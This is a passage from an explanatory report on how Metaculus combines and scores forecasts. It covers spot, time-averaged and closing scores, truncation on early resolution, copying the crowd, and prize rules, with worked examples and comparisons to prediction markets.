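| All years, at resolution | 0.116 | 0.121 |
| Since July 2018, at resolution | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| Since July 2018, averaged over the question's life | 0.156 | 0.147 |

The second and third rows matter more because Metaculus introduced the model only in June 2017. In those rows, the simple median is more accurate.

The person who had made the claim explained that the 24% came from comparing average log scores of 0.519 and 0.419, on the scale Metaculus then used. The 0.519 was the score of a "postdiction", a version of the model that learned from every question on the site. Those included questions that resolved after the one it was forecasting, so no reader could have had that forecast at the time.

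The model did keep a small lead on numeric and date questions after July 2018, with an average log score of 2.35 against 2.28 at resolution. Questions about when an AI milestone will arrive are of this type, but these results cover all topics, and a later section gives the model's record on AI questions. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and its old forecasts can now be seen only in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer.

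### Would a smaller, better crowd do better?

A platform could combine forecasts from only its best forecasters instead of weighting everyone by past accuracy. A Metaculus employee tested this on 1,033 binary questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, the employee ranked users by their reputation before the question opened, took the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, and combined their forecasts with the usual recency-weighted median.

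None of these small groups clearly beat the full crowd. The best five did worse on average than everyone else combined. The best 30 beat the remaining forecasters on questions with fewer than 200 participants, but did worse than them on questions with more participants. Removing the worst 5 to 30 users made the forecast slightly worse on average. The Metaculus Prediction beat the full crowd in most of these comparisons, which suggests that it is better to use past accuracy to weight forecasters than to exclude them.

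A weakness of the test is that it measures skill by reputation, which starts at −0.5 for new users. Dropping the lowest-ranked users may therefore mostly remove newcomers, some of whom are good forecasters. A small group also updates less often. Ten experts who spend one afternoon on a question may be more accurate than 200 amateurs at first, but less accurate a year later if only the amateurs have kept updating.

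Forecasters' skill appears more important in other research. Atanasov (2023), a review of work on identifying skilled forecasters, reports that their skill may matter more to a crowd's accuracy than the method of combining their forecasts. In 90 other data sets, small groups of the best past performers did slightly better than whole crowds, although that comparison used the average absolute error, which isn't a proper score. These findings contradict the Metaculus test less than they seem to, because a project that recruits and pays skilled people gets more effort and more frequent updates from them than a platform gets by filtering its volunteers.

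Adding forecasters improves accuracy, but mostly while the crowd is small. On 163 Metaculus questions, the Community Prediction's Brier score improved from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Some of that improvement probably came from news that arrived while the crowd was growing. Comparing different questions at the same stage avoids this problem. Across 626 questions, each doubling of the crowd was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower (95% confidence interval: 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher), so the data are also consistent with no effect.

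Popular questions are also easier on average. When another analysis removed questions whose answers were almost certain, most of the apparent advantage of popular questions vanished. Within a question, larger random samples of forecasters still improved accuracy, up to about 100 people.

Adding more forecasts to an average helps less and less when forecasters share errors. In a simple model where every forecaster's error has the same variance and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging n forecasts reduces the variance of the error to ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of what it was for one person. If ρ is 0.5, averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance to 55% and averaging 100 cuts it to 50.5%, but no number can cut it below 50%, because the remaining half comes from error that everyone shares. The crowd of about 1,800 on the weakly general AI question is far past the point where more people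 of the same kind would help much. If they all misread the same announcements from AI companies, adding more people like them won't correct the median.

### Looking for the last change of opinion

Metaculus' weights depend only on the order of the forecasts. *Kairosis* also looks at what the forecasts say, and tries to find the last time opinion shifted. It works in four steps:

1. Sort the probabilities into five bands, from 0–20% up to 80–100%.
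2. For each point in the sequence, compare the bands before and after it, and estimate the probability that the last shift happened there. The method starts from the assumption that a shift occurs about once every ten forecasts.
3. Give each forecast a weight equal to the probability that it came after the last shift.
4. Take the weighted median.

One of its examples is a 2017 question on whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. In early August that year, many people forecast within a short time and the typical probability rose. By October, the method gave weights between 0.8 and 1 to forecasts made after that burst, and less than 0.25 to earlier ones. If opinion had been steady, the weights would have declined gradually with each forecast's age.

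Its inventors tested it on 650 Metaculus questions, scoring each method's forecasts early, midway and late in the life of the question:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Kairosis, median | 0.137 |
| Kairosis, mean | 0.140 |
| Plain median | 0.143 |
| Median of the newest 20% of forecasts | 0.143 |
| Plain mean | 0.147 |
| Median with exponentially declining weights | 0.151 |

The Kairosis median was the only method tested that beat the plain median in all four comparisons. The gain was modest, and the test left out Metaculus' own square-root formula, so it doesn't show that Kairosis would improve on the Community Prediction. Its inventors also tested it on numeric questions, using single-number forecasts, and found a smaller advantage. Kairosis can't correct a crowd that reacts to news in the wrong direction, and on some questions it followed the crowd quickly and closely to the wrong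 answer.

### Other platforms and markets

Good Judgment Open uses a simpler rule, displaying the mean of the newest 40% of current forecasts. Until August 2022 it displayed their median. Its staff chose 40% because, in their experience, it balanced recent activity against older views. With 1,800 forecasters, Good Judgment Open would count the newest 720 equally and ignore the rest, while on Metaculus the newest 57 would hold half the weight. Good Judgment Open's number is therefore steadier than Metaculus's and slower to react.

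Prediction markets combine opinions through trading, without any such formula. A share that pays $1 if an event happens might cost 60 cents. Someone who thinks the probability is 70% expects to gain 10 cents on each share and buys, which pushes the price up, while someone who thinks it is 50% sells and pushes the price down. The price settles where the two sides balance, and people usually read it as a probability. Traders who stake more money move the price further. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* makes this weighting explicit by averaging forecasts in proportion to the amount wagered on each. If one forecaster says 60% and stakes $10 while another says 80% and stakes $30, the result is 75%.

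Bosse's *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compared the Community Prediction with prices on Manifold, a market that runs mainly on play money. It used 64 binary questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Averaged over the time that both versions were open, the Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. Metaculus scored better on 48 of the 64 questions, and the difference was statistically significant.

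Bosse, who works for Metaculus, lists several reasons for caution. The questions were not a random sample, they all came from Metaculus, and many concerned the war in Ukraine, so their outcomes were not independent. Metaculus also had far more forecasters on these questions than Manifold did, so the result may mainly show that a large crowd beats a market with few traders. Some of Manifold's markets had gone stale, and its prices fluctuated more than Metaculus's forecasts.

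A heavily traded prediction market might be more accurate. In the discussion of *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, a commenter pointed out that traders can profit by being first to act on news, so prices on the most popular markets usually adjust within minutes. Metaculus' recency weighting typically takes days to adjust.

Wider comparisons have found no overall winner. *Calibration City*, by the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto, matched 931 markets across Metaculus, Manifold and two real-money markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi led by only a few percent. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus did best on scientific topics. Real money doesn't seem to be essential for accuracy. Hypermind's *Accuracy Report* (2026) found the company's own play-money market about as accurate and well calibrated as Polymarket and Kalshi.

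Results from the large markets may be weak evidence of how well markets forecast AI. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) reports that about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi goes to sports betting. Unless a market pays interest, traders who bet on a distant AI milestone also give up the interest their money could earn in a savings account. If interest rates are 4%, a certain payment of $1 in ten years is worth only 68 cents today, so the market price can be well below the probability that traders assign to the milestone. Metaculus avoids this problem because forecasting there ties up no money.

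## What is a spot score, and how does it differ from scoring at the end?

Metaculus' community median scored better at resolution than when averaged over each question's life, because the two scores grade forecasts from different times.

A spot score grades only the forecast that stood at one specified time. Metaculus calculates its spot Baseline and spot Peer scores with the same formulas as its ordinary Baseline and Peer scores.

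### Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus builds both scores from the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with one that gives every outcome the same probability. On a binary question it is

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and each further halving of p costs 100 points.

| Probability given to what happened | Baseline score |
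|---|---|
| 99.9% | +99.9 |
| 90% | +85 |
| 80% | +68 |
| 60% | +26 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −74 |
| 10% | −232 |
| 0.1% | −897 |

With N options instead of two, the logarithm has base N. Someone who gives the right answer 50% therefore scores 0 on a binary question but +50 on a question with four options, where guessing blindly means giving each option 25%.

For dates and quantities, Metaculus first rescales the question's range to a length of 1. The formula, which Metaculus spells out in an April 2024 version of its scoring FAQ, is

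Baseline score = 100 × (ln f − ln b) / 2,

where f is the height of the forecaster's curve at the outcome and b is the height of a flat curve. If both ends of the range are closed, b is 1. It is 0.95 with one open end and 0.9 with two, because the flat curve puts 5% of its probability beyond each open end. Metaculus chose the 2 by trial, so that average scores would come out roughly the same as on binary questions. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over a tenth of a closed range has a curve about 10 high there. She scores about +115 if the outcome falls in that tenth and −230 if it falls elsewhere in the range. The highest possible score is +183.

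The Peer score compares a forecaster with the other people on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between her log score and each of theirs:

Peer score = 100 × average of (ln p − ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that another forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast a question that resolves Yes:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Log score | Average log score of the other two | Peer score |
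|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | −0.223 | −1.060 | +84 |
| Bailey | 60% | −0.511 | −0.916 | +41 |
| Cedar | 20% | −1.609 | −0.367 | −124 |

The three scores add up to zero, apart from rounding, as Peer scores on a question always do.

The median of the three forecasts, 60%, would score +27 against all of them. A crowd's median usually outscores most of the crowd, and Metaculus reports an average Peer score of 12.9 for its Community Prediction. To score 12.9 at a given moment on a binary question, a forecaster must give the actual outcome about 1.14 times the probability that the others typically gave it.

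On date and numeric questions, the score uses the heights of the forecast curves instead of probabilities. Metaculus' printed formula doesn't divide by 2 for these questions, but its published limits of +408 and −408 follow only if it does.

Baseline and Peer scores can give very different impressions of the same forecast. If everyone says 95% and the answer is Yes, everyone gets a Baseline score of +93 and a Peer score of 0. The Baseline score is high because the question was easy. The Peer score corrects for that but doesn't measure how good the crowd was as a whole.

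### When a score appears and which forecast it grades

A spot score is not an early result, available once the spot time has passed. Like every other score, it has to wait for the resolution. Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), which compared the best AI system in a forecasting tournament with the top five participants, had these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
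|---|---|
| 23 June | Question opens |
| 28 June | Spot scoring time |
| 23 August | Question closes |
| 1 September | Scheduled resolution |
| 16 September | Actual resolution |

The forecasts that would count for the spot score were fixed by the evening of 28 June, but nobody could grade them for another 80 days. After the question closed, Metaculus showed a final median of 82.5%, with an interval from 70.8% to 93.1%. It listed the question as waiting to be resolved, so there were still no scores.

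Once the answer was known, Metaculus could grade the forecasts in any of three ways:

| Type of score | What it grades | On this question |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | The forecast standing at one specified time | 28 June |
| Time-averaged | Every forecast, in proportion to how long it stood | 23 June to 23 August |
| Closing | The last forecast standing when forecasting ends | 23 August |

For a time-averaged score, Metaculus averages the forecaster's score over every instant between the question's opening and its scheduled close. A forecast that stood for an hour therefore counts one twenty-fourth as much as one that stood for a day.

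Metaculus averages its ordinary Baseline and Peer scores over time. It says that most forecasting sites do the same, and that it does so because it wants people to keep their forecasts up to date.

A spot time can come at any point. In Metaculus' 2025 tournament for bots, each question stayed open for only two hours and the spot time was the moment it closed, so the spot Peer score was also a closing score. Other contests pick a date. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) ranked entrants on a snapshot of their forecasts from 17 January. A spot score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long before the outcome its spot time fell.

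### The hidden period and the reveal time

Unless a question specifies otherwise, its spot time is when Metaculus first shows the Community Prediction. Until then, people can forecast but can't see that prediction. This hidden period lasts two or three days by default, and several weeks on some tournament questions.

The hidden period keeps the first few forecasts from anchoring later ones, and it also makes it harder to score well by copying. The Community Prediction is more accurate than most of its contributors, so a program that repeats it will do well without adding any information. Metaculus (2022) calculated that such a program would have won its Trade Signal Tournament and taken about 15% of the prize money. Ten friends running copies of the program would almost certainly have taken most of the money.

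In November 2021, Metaculus added hidden periods to its tournaments, during which forecasters can't see the crowd's forecast. A program could still enter 50% during the hidden period and copy the crowd's forecast once it appeared. Metaculus tested this strategy on data from two tournaments and found that hiding the forecast for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have moved the program into the bottom half of the rankings.

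Copying still helps forecasters on the ordinary leaderboards. When a reader raised this, Metaculus agreed that someone who copied the Community Prediction at all times would build up a high Baseline total, and said that hidden periods only somewhat reduce the problem.

The reveal time is a natural time to grade individual judgment because it is the last moment before forecasters can copy the crowd's published forecast. When Metaculus overhauled its scores in late 2023, it suggested a leaderboard based on forecasts at that time. It also considered grading each person's forecast 10% of the way through a question's life. That would give people longer to enter a forecast, but they might have seen the crowd's by then.

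The weakly general AI question has a spot time of 20 January 2020, which is before that suggestion was made. Metaculus presumably added the spot time afterwards, in which case the people who forecast in those first two days didn't know their answers would count separately.

Forecasts made in the hidden period are not fully independent, because forecasters can read comments and arguments about the question before answering. In the summer of 2026, for example, a Metaculus question on whether the crowd would beat the journalist Dylan Matthews in a tournament had 19 forecasters while its Community Prediction was still marked "Revealed next week". Metaculus was already showing seven comments and a list of arguments for and against.

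### One forecaster, scored three ways

Suppose a binary question about an AI milestone is open for 100 days and resolves Yes at the end. A forecaster says 30% for the first 10 days, 60% for the next 40 and 90% for the last 50. The spot time is day 5.

- The spot score grades the 30%, and is −74.
- The closing score grades the 90%, and is +85.
- The time-averaged score is 0.1 × (−73.7) + 0.4 × 26.3 + 0.5 × 84.8, or about +46.

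The average is taken over her scores, not her probabilities. Her average probability was 72%, and someone who said 72% throughout would have scored +53. Her score was lower because, under the log score, her bad start lost her more points than her good finish gained.

If the same forecasts had come before a No, the order would be reversed:

| Outcome | Spot score | Time-averaged score | Closing score |
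|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −74 | +46 | +85 |
| No | +49 | −124 | −232 |

The forecaster moved towards Yes as the weeks passed. A closing score counts that change in full, raising her score if she was right and lowering it if she was wrong, while the spot score does not count it.

The spot time matters a lot when a forecaster changes her mind early. If the reveal came on day 15 instead of day 5, her spot score after a Yes would be +26, a difference of 100 points for the same forecasts.

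The example assumes that each forecast stands until she replaces it. With Metaculus' automatic withdrawal at its default setting, each forecast would lapse after 10 days unless she reaffirmed it. If she visited only on the opening day, day 10 and day 50, she would have no active forecast from day 20 to day 50 or after day 60. Her time-averaged score would fall from +46 to +4, and she would have no closing forecast to grade. Her spot score would still be −74.

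### Coverage and missing forecasts

Metaculus defines coverage as the share of a question's lifetime during which a person had an active forecast. For a spot score, however, coverage is 100% for anyone with an active forecast at the spot time and 0% for everyone else. A closing score uses the same rule, but checks for an active forecast at the end of the question.

Metaculus has an example with the same three forecasters on a question that is open for five days and resolves Yes. Alex says 80% throughout. Bailey says 60% but withdraws after the third day, and Cedar says 20% from the second day onwards. If the spot time is the end of the first day, their Peer scores are:

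| Forecaster | Spot | Time-averaged | Closing | Share of the five days covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | +29 | +95 | +139 | 100% |
| Bailey | −29 | +10 | none | 60% |
| Cedar | none | −105 | −139 | 80% |

Alex never changes the forecast, but the scores range from +29 to +139 because a Peer score depends on who else is forecasting at the time. On the first day, the only other forecaster is Bailey, whose forecast is nearly as close to the truth as Alex's. On the last day, it is Cedar, whose forecast is far from the truth. Bailey scores below average on the first day but above average over the whole period, because Bailey and Cedar overlap for two days. Cedar has the worst forecast of the three and gets no spot score.

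A forecaster who joins after the spot score is taken cannot earn one, even if they turn out to be right. In the 100-day example, someone who joined on day 6 and forecast 90% until the end would have a time-averaged score of +80, a closing score of +85 and no spot score.

When Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over time, it assigns zero to the days before their first forecast or after a withdrawal. On the Baseline scale, zero is the score for a forecast of 50%, and on the Peer scale it means doing as well as the others on average. This wouldn't work with the Brier score, where zero is a perfect score and the best strategy would be not to forecast.

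In a tournament that adds up spot scores, a missing forecast also counts as zero, which hurts anyone who could have expected a positive score. Metaculus ranked the bots in its spring 2026 tournament by the sum of their spot Peer scores over 297 questions. A bot called futuresearch had an average high enough for the top five, but it had answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. Metaculus prefers the sum because a high average over a few questions may be luck.

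### When a question resolves early

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline. They can resolve Yes at any time, but can resolve No only at the end. Suppose a question opens at the start of 2026 and asks whether an AI system will pass a certain test "before 2030", and a system passes at the end of 2026. A forecaster who said 80% all along has a Baseline score of +68 for that year. Under a rule called truncation, Metaculus counts the remaining three years as zero and still includes them in the average, so her time-averaged score is only +17.

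People who were right often find it unfair. Without truncation, though, the score would no longer be proper.

To see why, suppose the test takes place only twice, at the end of 2026 and at the end of 2029. The forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that a system will pass the first time and, if none does, a 10% chance that one will pass the second time. Her honest forecast is 37% during 2026 (30% plus 10% of the remaining 70%) and, if the question is still open, 10% after that.

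Now suppose Metaculus averaged only over the time before resolution. Her 2026 forecast would make up her whole score if a system passed that year, and only a quarter of it otherwise. A high forecast in 2026 would therefore usually count in full when it was right, but only a quarter as much when it was wrong. In her calculation, Yes gets a weight of 0.30 + 0.07 × ¼ = 0.3175 and No gets 0.63 × ¼ = 0.1575, so the forecast with the best expected score is 0.3175 / (0.3175 + 0.1575), or 67%.

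| Her forecast during 2026 | Expected score without truncation | Expected score with truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 37%, her real belief | +19 | +29 |
| 67% | +32 | +22 |

Truncation gives 2026 a quarter of the weight whatever happens, so forecasters again get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus gives a more extreme example, in which a worker may lose his job this week or at the end of the year. Without truncation, a forecaster who says 99% this week nearly doubles his expected score, from +36 to +68.

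This would also work if the remaining time counted as a fixed number other than zero, as long as forecasters couldn't influence it. For scores that compare forecasters with each other, Metaculus explains the zero by supposing that the question stayed open after the answer was known and everyone moved to 100%. From then on, no one would do better than anyone else, so everyone would score zero.

Truncation can shrink the score on a long AI question to almost zero. The Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), about a benchmark of abstract puzzles, opened on 24 July 2024 and was due to close on 31 December 2199. It resolved to 20 December 2024, after 149 days, or 0.23% of its planned life. The page lists a Baseline score of 0.4 for the crowd of only four people.

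The maximum score is 183, and 0.23% of that is 0.43, so no forecast could have scored much higher than this, even though it looks barely better than chance. During the 149 days, the crowd must have been scoring at least +150. Its median of July 2026 was a year and a half too late, but it still scored well because the flat curve it was compared with spread its probability over 175 years.

The weakly general AI question will have the same problem. If it resolved at the start of 2028, it would have been open for 8 of its planned 180 years, and even a perfect forecaster would get a time-averaged Baseline score of about +8. Spot scores avoid this because they don't depend on how long a forecast stood. The forecasts from 20 January 2020 would get their full score whether the system arrived in 2028 or in 2128.

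Metaculus makes an exception to truncation when an event's timing doesn't affect its outcome. For example, weather may delay a rocket launch by weeks, but the delay hardly changes the chance of success, so Metaculus may move the closing date back to just before the launch and drop the days after that date from the average. The exception doesn't cover questions about when an AI milestone will arrive or whether it will come before a deadline, because timing affects the answer.

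A question could resolve before its spot time, and Metaculus' scoring FAQ gives no rule for that case. The simplest treatment would be to give nobody a spot score, which would keep the rule proper because no forecast could change the result. Grading the last forecast before the resolution would again reward forecasters who misstate their views. A forecaster could say 99% until just before the spot time, score very well if the event came early, and otherwise switch to her real view at the last minute. Questions should seldom resolve that early when the crowd's number is hidden for two or three days, but they might when it is hidden for weeks.

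### How timing changes a published record

A track record depends heavily on which forecasts it includes. The recalculation that tested the Metaculus Prediction also graded the community median at three different times, over all years and topics:

| Forecasts graded | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score on Metaculus' old scale (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.121 | 0.420 |
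| At close | 0.123 | 0.412 |
| All times | 0.153 | 0.274 |

The crowd scores almost the same at resolution and at close, but much worse over all times, meaning at a randomly chosen moment while the question was open. The gap is about the same as that between a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 86% or 14% and one who always says 81% or 19%. It is also about six times the difference between the median and the geometric mean of odds in the comparison of averaging methods. Two equally skilled crowds could easily appear to differ in skill if their platforms score them at different times.

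Metaculus' track-record page has by default evaluated forecasts at resolution, when they are most accurate. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a Brier score of 0.126 over all times for questions resolved by 13 March 2023. The default setting gives 0.092, and a reader who tried to check the paper's figure had apparently used that setting.

The crowd's forecasts can also be sorted by how long before the resolution they stood:

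| Time before resolution | Number of questions | Community median's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 |

Accuracy falls steadily as forecasts are made earlier, up to a year before resolution. But the rows cover different questions, because only a question that was open for at least a year can have a forecast from a year before its resolution. Questions that stay open longer resolve Yes a little less often, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. The table may therefore understate how much harder it is to forecast further ahead. The 5-year figure is based on eight questions and could be mostly chance. A later section gives the corresponding figures for AI questions, which are worse.

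Metaculus has changed its advice on when a question should close. It used to recommend closing between half and two-thirds of the way from opening to resolution, but now recommends closing just before the answer comes out, if that date is known. The forecast scored at close may therefore have been made months before the answer on an old question, but only the day before on a new one, when much of the uncertainty has gone.

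None of these figures is a spot score at the reveal time. Such a score would probably be worse than the average over all times, because it is based on the crowd's forecast two or three days after a question opens, when few people have answered and little news has come in.

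## What does a spot score reward, and where is it used?

A spot score taken at the reveal rewards people for their own judgment, because they can't yet copy the crowd. To see why copying pays, suppose Alex, Bailey and Cedar again say 80%, 60% and 20%. Their mean forecast is 53%, and it gets a better Brier score than they do on average, whichever way the question resolves:

| Outcome | Average of the three Brier scores | Brier score of the mean forecast |
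|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.280 | 0.218 |
| No | 0.347 | 0.284 |

Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen prove the general case in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. One of them, then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the median on every question.

Copying can also make the crowd forecast slower to reflect new information. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who copy to collect points seldom return to update their forecasts, so many old copies dilute the forecasts that use new information. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight, but a fresh copy still reduces the weight of forecasts from people who did their own research.

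### How Metaculus tried to stop copying

Metaculus first dealt with copying in its tournaments, where copiers could win money. Its old tournament score was the logarithm of the ratio of a person's forecast to the crowd's median, so a copier always scored zero. A zero still earned money, because each person's share of the prize pool was proportional to their coverage multiplied by e^score, and e⁰ is 1. A copier with full coverage therefore won more than anyone who did worse than the crowd.

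In a Metaculus example with a $1,000 prize pool and the median hidden for the first half of each question, a bot that copies the median once it is revealed wins $68. The bot wins nothing if only coverage during the hidden period counts. Metaculus used this stricter version in all its early tournaments with hidden periods. Hiding the median until the end would stop copying altogether, but Metaculus also wants to give the public an accurate forecast while the question is open.

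In November 2023, Metaculus began using the Peer score in place of a score that compared each forecaster with the crowd's median. Most people had negative scores under the old system because the crowd is hard to beat, and Metaculus says many found this demoralizing. But the change made copying the crowd's forecast more attractive, because a copier used to score exactly zero and could now earn the crowd's Peer score, which is usually positive. If a question is open for 60 days and the crowd's forecast is hidden for three of them, a copier can match the crowd for 95% of the time.

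Metaculus suggested a leaderboard for forecasts at the reveal to reward people with good judgment who would rather forecast once than follow the news for months. Under a time-averaged score, these people can do badly just because they forgot to update. The leaderboard would also stop rewarding people for looking for questions where the crowd hadn't yet reacted to the news. A spot score at the reveal works in the same way.

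### What each timing rewards

Suppose a question is open for 100 days and resolves Yes. The crowd says 60% for the first 50 days, 80% for the next 40 and 95% for the last 10, and Metaculus reveals its forecast after three days. A researcher studies the question at the start and says 80% throughout. A copier says 50% until the reveal and then follows the crowd. A latecomer says 99% on the last day. Their Baseline scores are:

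| Forecaster | Spot | Time-averaged | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | +68 | +68 | +68 |
| Copier | 0 | +49 | +93 |
| Latecomer | none | +1 | +99 |

The spot score favours the researcher, who made up her own mind early. The closing score reverses the order, because by the last day the news and the crowd have made the answer fairly clear. The time-averaged score rewards people for starting early and keeping their forecasts up to date. If the researcher had moved to 95% for the last ten days, her time-averaged score would have risen to +70, but her spot score would have stayed the same.

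A spot score does not reflect anything forecasters learn after the reveal. If an AI company announced a breakthrough in the second month, the first forecaster to understand it would not earn a higher spot score. The score also excludes latecomers, which on the weakly general AI question means everyone who joined after the first two days. If all prizes depended on spot scores, forecasters would have no financial reason to update after the reveal, and the Community Prediction could soon become outdated.

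The Metaculus Cup, a four-month tournament that runs three times a year, uses time-averaged scores, which Metaculus says reward "accuracy and consistency". New questions on current events open every Monday and many close early, which suits people who follow the news from week to week.

Timing also affects whether people share what they know. Helping a rival lowers your own Peer score, and Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of Metaculus' top ten forecasters had commented on no more than 21% of the questions they forecast. Sharing information can't hurt your score after the spot time, because every forecast that counts is already in, but in a tournament with time-averaged scores it can hurt until the end. To offset this, the Metaculus Cup has separate prizes for the best comments. In the autumn 2026 Cup, Metaculus will also add $2,500 to the $5,000 prize pool if the Community Prediction beats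 a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, which gives rivals some reason to help one another.

### A rule that rewarded exaggeration

Metaculus counts the time left after an early resolution so that forecasters have no reason to exaggerate. Sempere and Lawsen proved in 2021 that the rule used by Good Judgment Open gave forecasters such a reason. The rule averaged the Brier score only up to the resolution, so a question that was due to last a year but resolved after two weeks counted as much as one that ran the whole year.

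In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question resolves No after 52 weeks. A forecaster says p for the first two weeks and, if the question is still open, 0% afterwards. Her expected score, where lower is better, is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

The best value of p is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%, where 2/52 is the share of the year that her early forecast covers if the answer is No.

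| Forecast for the first two weeks | Expected score under Good Judgment Open's rule | Expected score if those weeks always count for 2/52 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, her real belief | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 74% | 0.026 | 0.019 |

The exaggeration grows as the early period gets shorter. For someone who sees a 1% chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question, the paper gives a best forecast of 99.86%. That appears to be an arithmetic error, because the paper's own formula gives 88%, which is still a large exaggeration.

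Sempere and Lawsen found a pattern like this on a real question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's early forecasts were far too high. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters did this on purpose, since people can learn from their scores what works without knowing why.

The flaw could also account for some of the benefit that researchers have found from extremizing. If an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and can't happen later, a forecast of 75% has the best expected score under this rule. Sempere and Lawsen put the advantage from improper scoring at roughly 10% to 20% in their examples. They note that the Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting tournament, reported a lead of 35% to 72% over other teams, so the flaw could explain only part of its success.

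Counting the remaining time corrects the scoring formula, but it can't make forecasters care about points they would receive years later. A top forecaster on CSET-Foretell, which used the same software as Good Judgment Open, gave this reason when explaining his forecast on a question about antitrust lawsuits. A Yes would earn him many points, but a No could come only years later, when "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". Many AI questions with distant deadlines have the same problem, and spot scores don't solve it.

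### Guessing on many questions

Even a proper rule doesn't determine which questions people should answer or how much work they should put in. If a site ranks people by average Brier score, someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every question where the true chance is between 20% and 80%. Sempere and Lawsen show that she should expect such a question to make her average worse even if she knows the exact chance.

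Adding up scores can create the opposite problem by rewarding careless forecasts on many questions. The points Metaculus used until late 2023 were proper, but on many questions even a forecaster who was as wrong as possible gained some. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes an objection from the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo that someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would earn more points than someone who spent an hour researching one. The careless guesser would lose money in a prediction market.

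Anthony Aguirre, the Metaculus founder, replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, so a small reward for taking part is worthwhile. He said careful forecasters still earn more per question, and the best strategy for lazy people is to copy the crowd, which does not change the median.

The reply is sound when someone copies, but less so once the copies are out of date. Copies also make the crowd look more certain than it is, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledged.

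Peer scores solve part of the problem, because a careless guess that does worse than other people's forecasts loses points. Metaculus tried several ways of ranking people by these scores. When it used a simple average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. If someone has answered fewer than 40, Metaculus now counts the missing questions as zeros, so an average of +30 on ten questions becomes a ranking score of +7.5.

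### Prizes and risk

Prizes can tempt people to take risks even under a proper rule. If only the top three win money, fourth place is no better than last, so it may be worth making a risky forecast that usually fails but sometimes lifts someone into the top three.

Sempere and Lawsen tested this with a simulated tournament of five questions. One competitor knew the true probability distribution for every question and faced 30 opponents. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Misreporting on one question raised this to 16.2%, and on two questions to 17.3%. In tournaments with about ten or more questions, she had much less to gain by misreporting on one.

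For new tournaments since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked people by their total Peer score and paid them in proportion to the square of that total. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example in which three forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 win 76%, 19% and 5% of the money. Under the old formula, one person sometimes won more than 90%.

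In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain applied several formulas to past tournaments. On average, the old formula gave the best forecaster 41% of the prize money and the top ten 61%. Squared Peer scores would have given them 21% and 73%. Squared Baseline scores had another drawback, because easy questions raise everyone's Baseline total and would have changed how the money was shared.

Squaring the total still rewards risk, because a forecaster gains more prize money from good luck than she loses from equally bad luck. If her scores on N independent questions have mean m and variance v, the expected square of her total is N²m² + Nv. The second term is a bonus for variable scores, and its share of the expected square shrinks as N grows. The winning bot in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament averaged 18.9 points per question, with a standard deviation of about 32. For a forecaster with that mean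 and standard deviation, the bonus would be over a third of the expected square with 5 questions and 1% with 288, the number the bot answered. Metaculus therefore calls its prize rule "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions.

Questions about AI are often related. If progress speeds up, many questions about test scores, product releases and company revenue may turn out the same way. Someone who forecasts too high on all of them is making one large bet, and squaring makes that bet more attractive. Metaculus can give strongly related questions less weight, but only if its organisers notice the connection.

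### AI forecasters against professionals

The main published results based on spot scores come from FutureEval, Metaculus' series of contests between AI forecasting bots and people. A bot can check the news and revise its forecast every hour, day and night, which a person can't, so a time-averaged score would mix skill in judging a question with the ability to update constantly. According to Metaculus, most questions in its main bot tournaments were to come from the site's ordinary feed, where a bot scored after the crowd forecast was revealed could copy it. A spot score taken at or before the reveal avoids both problems.

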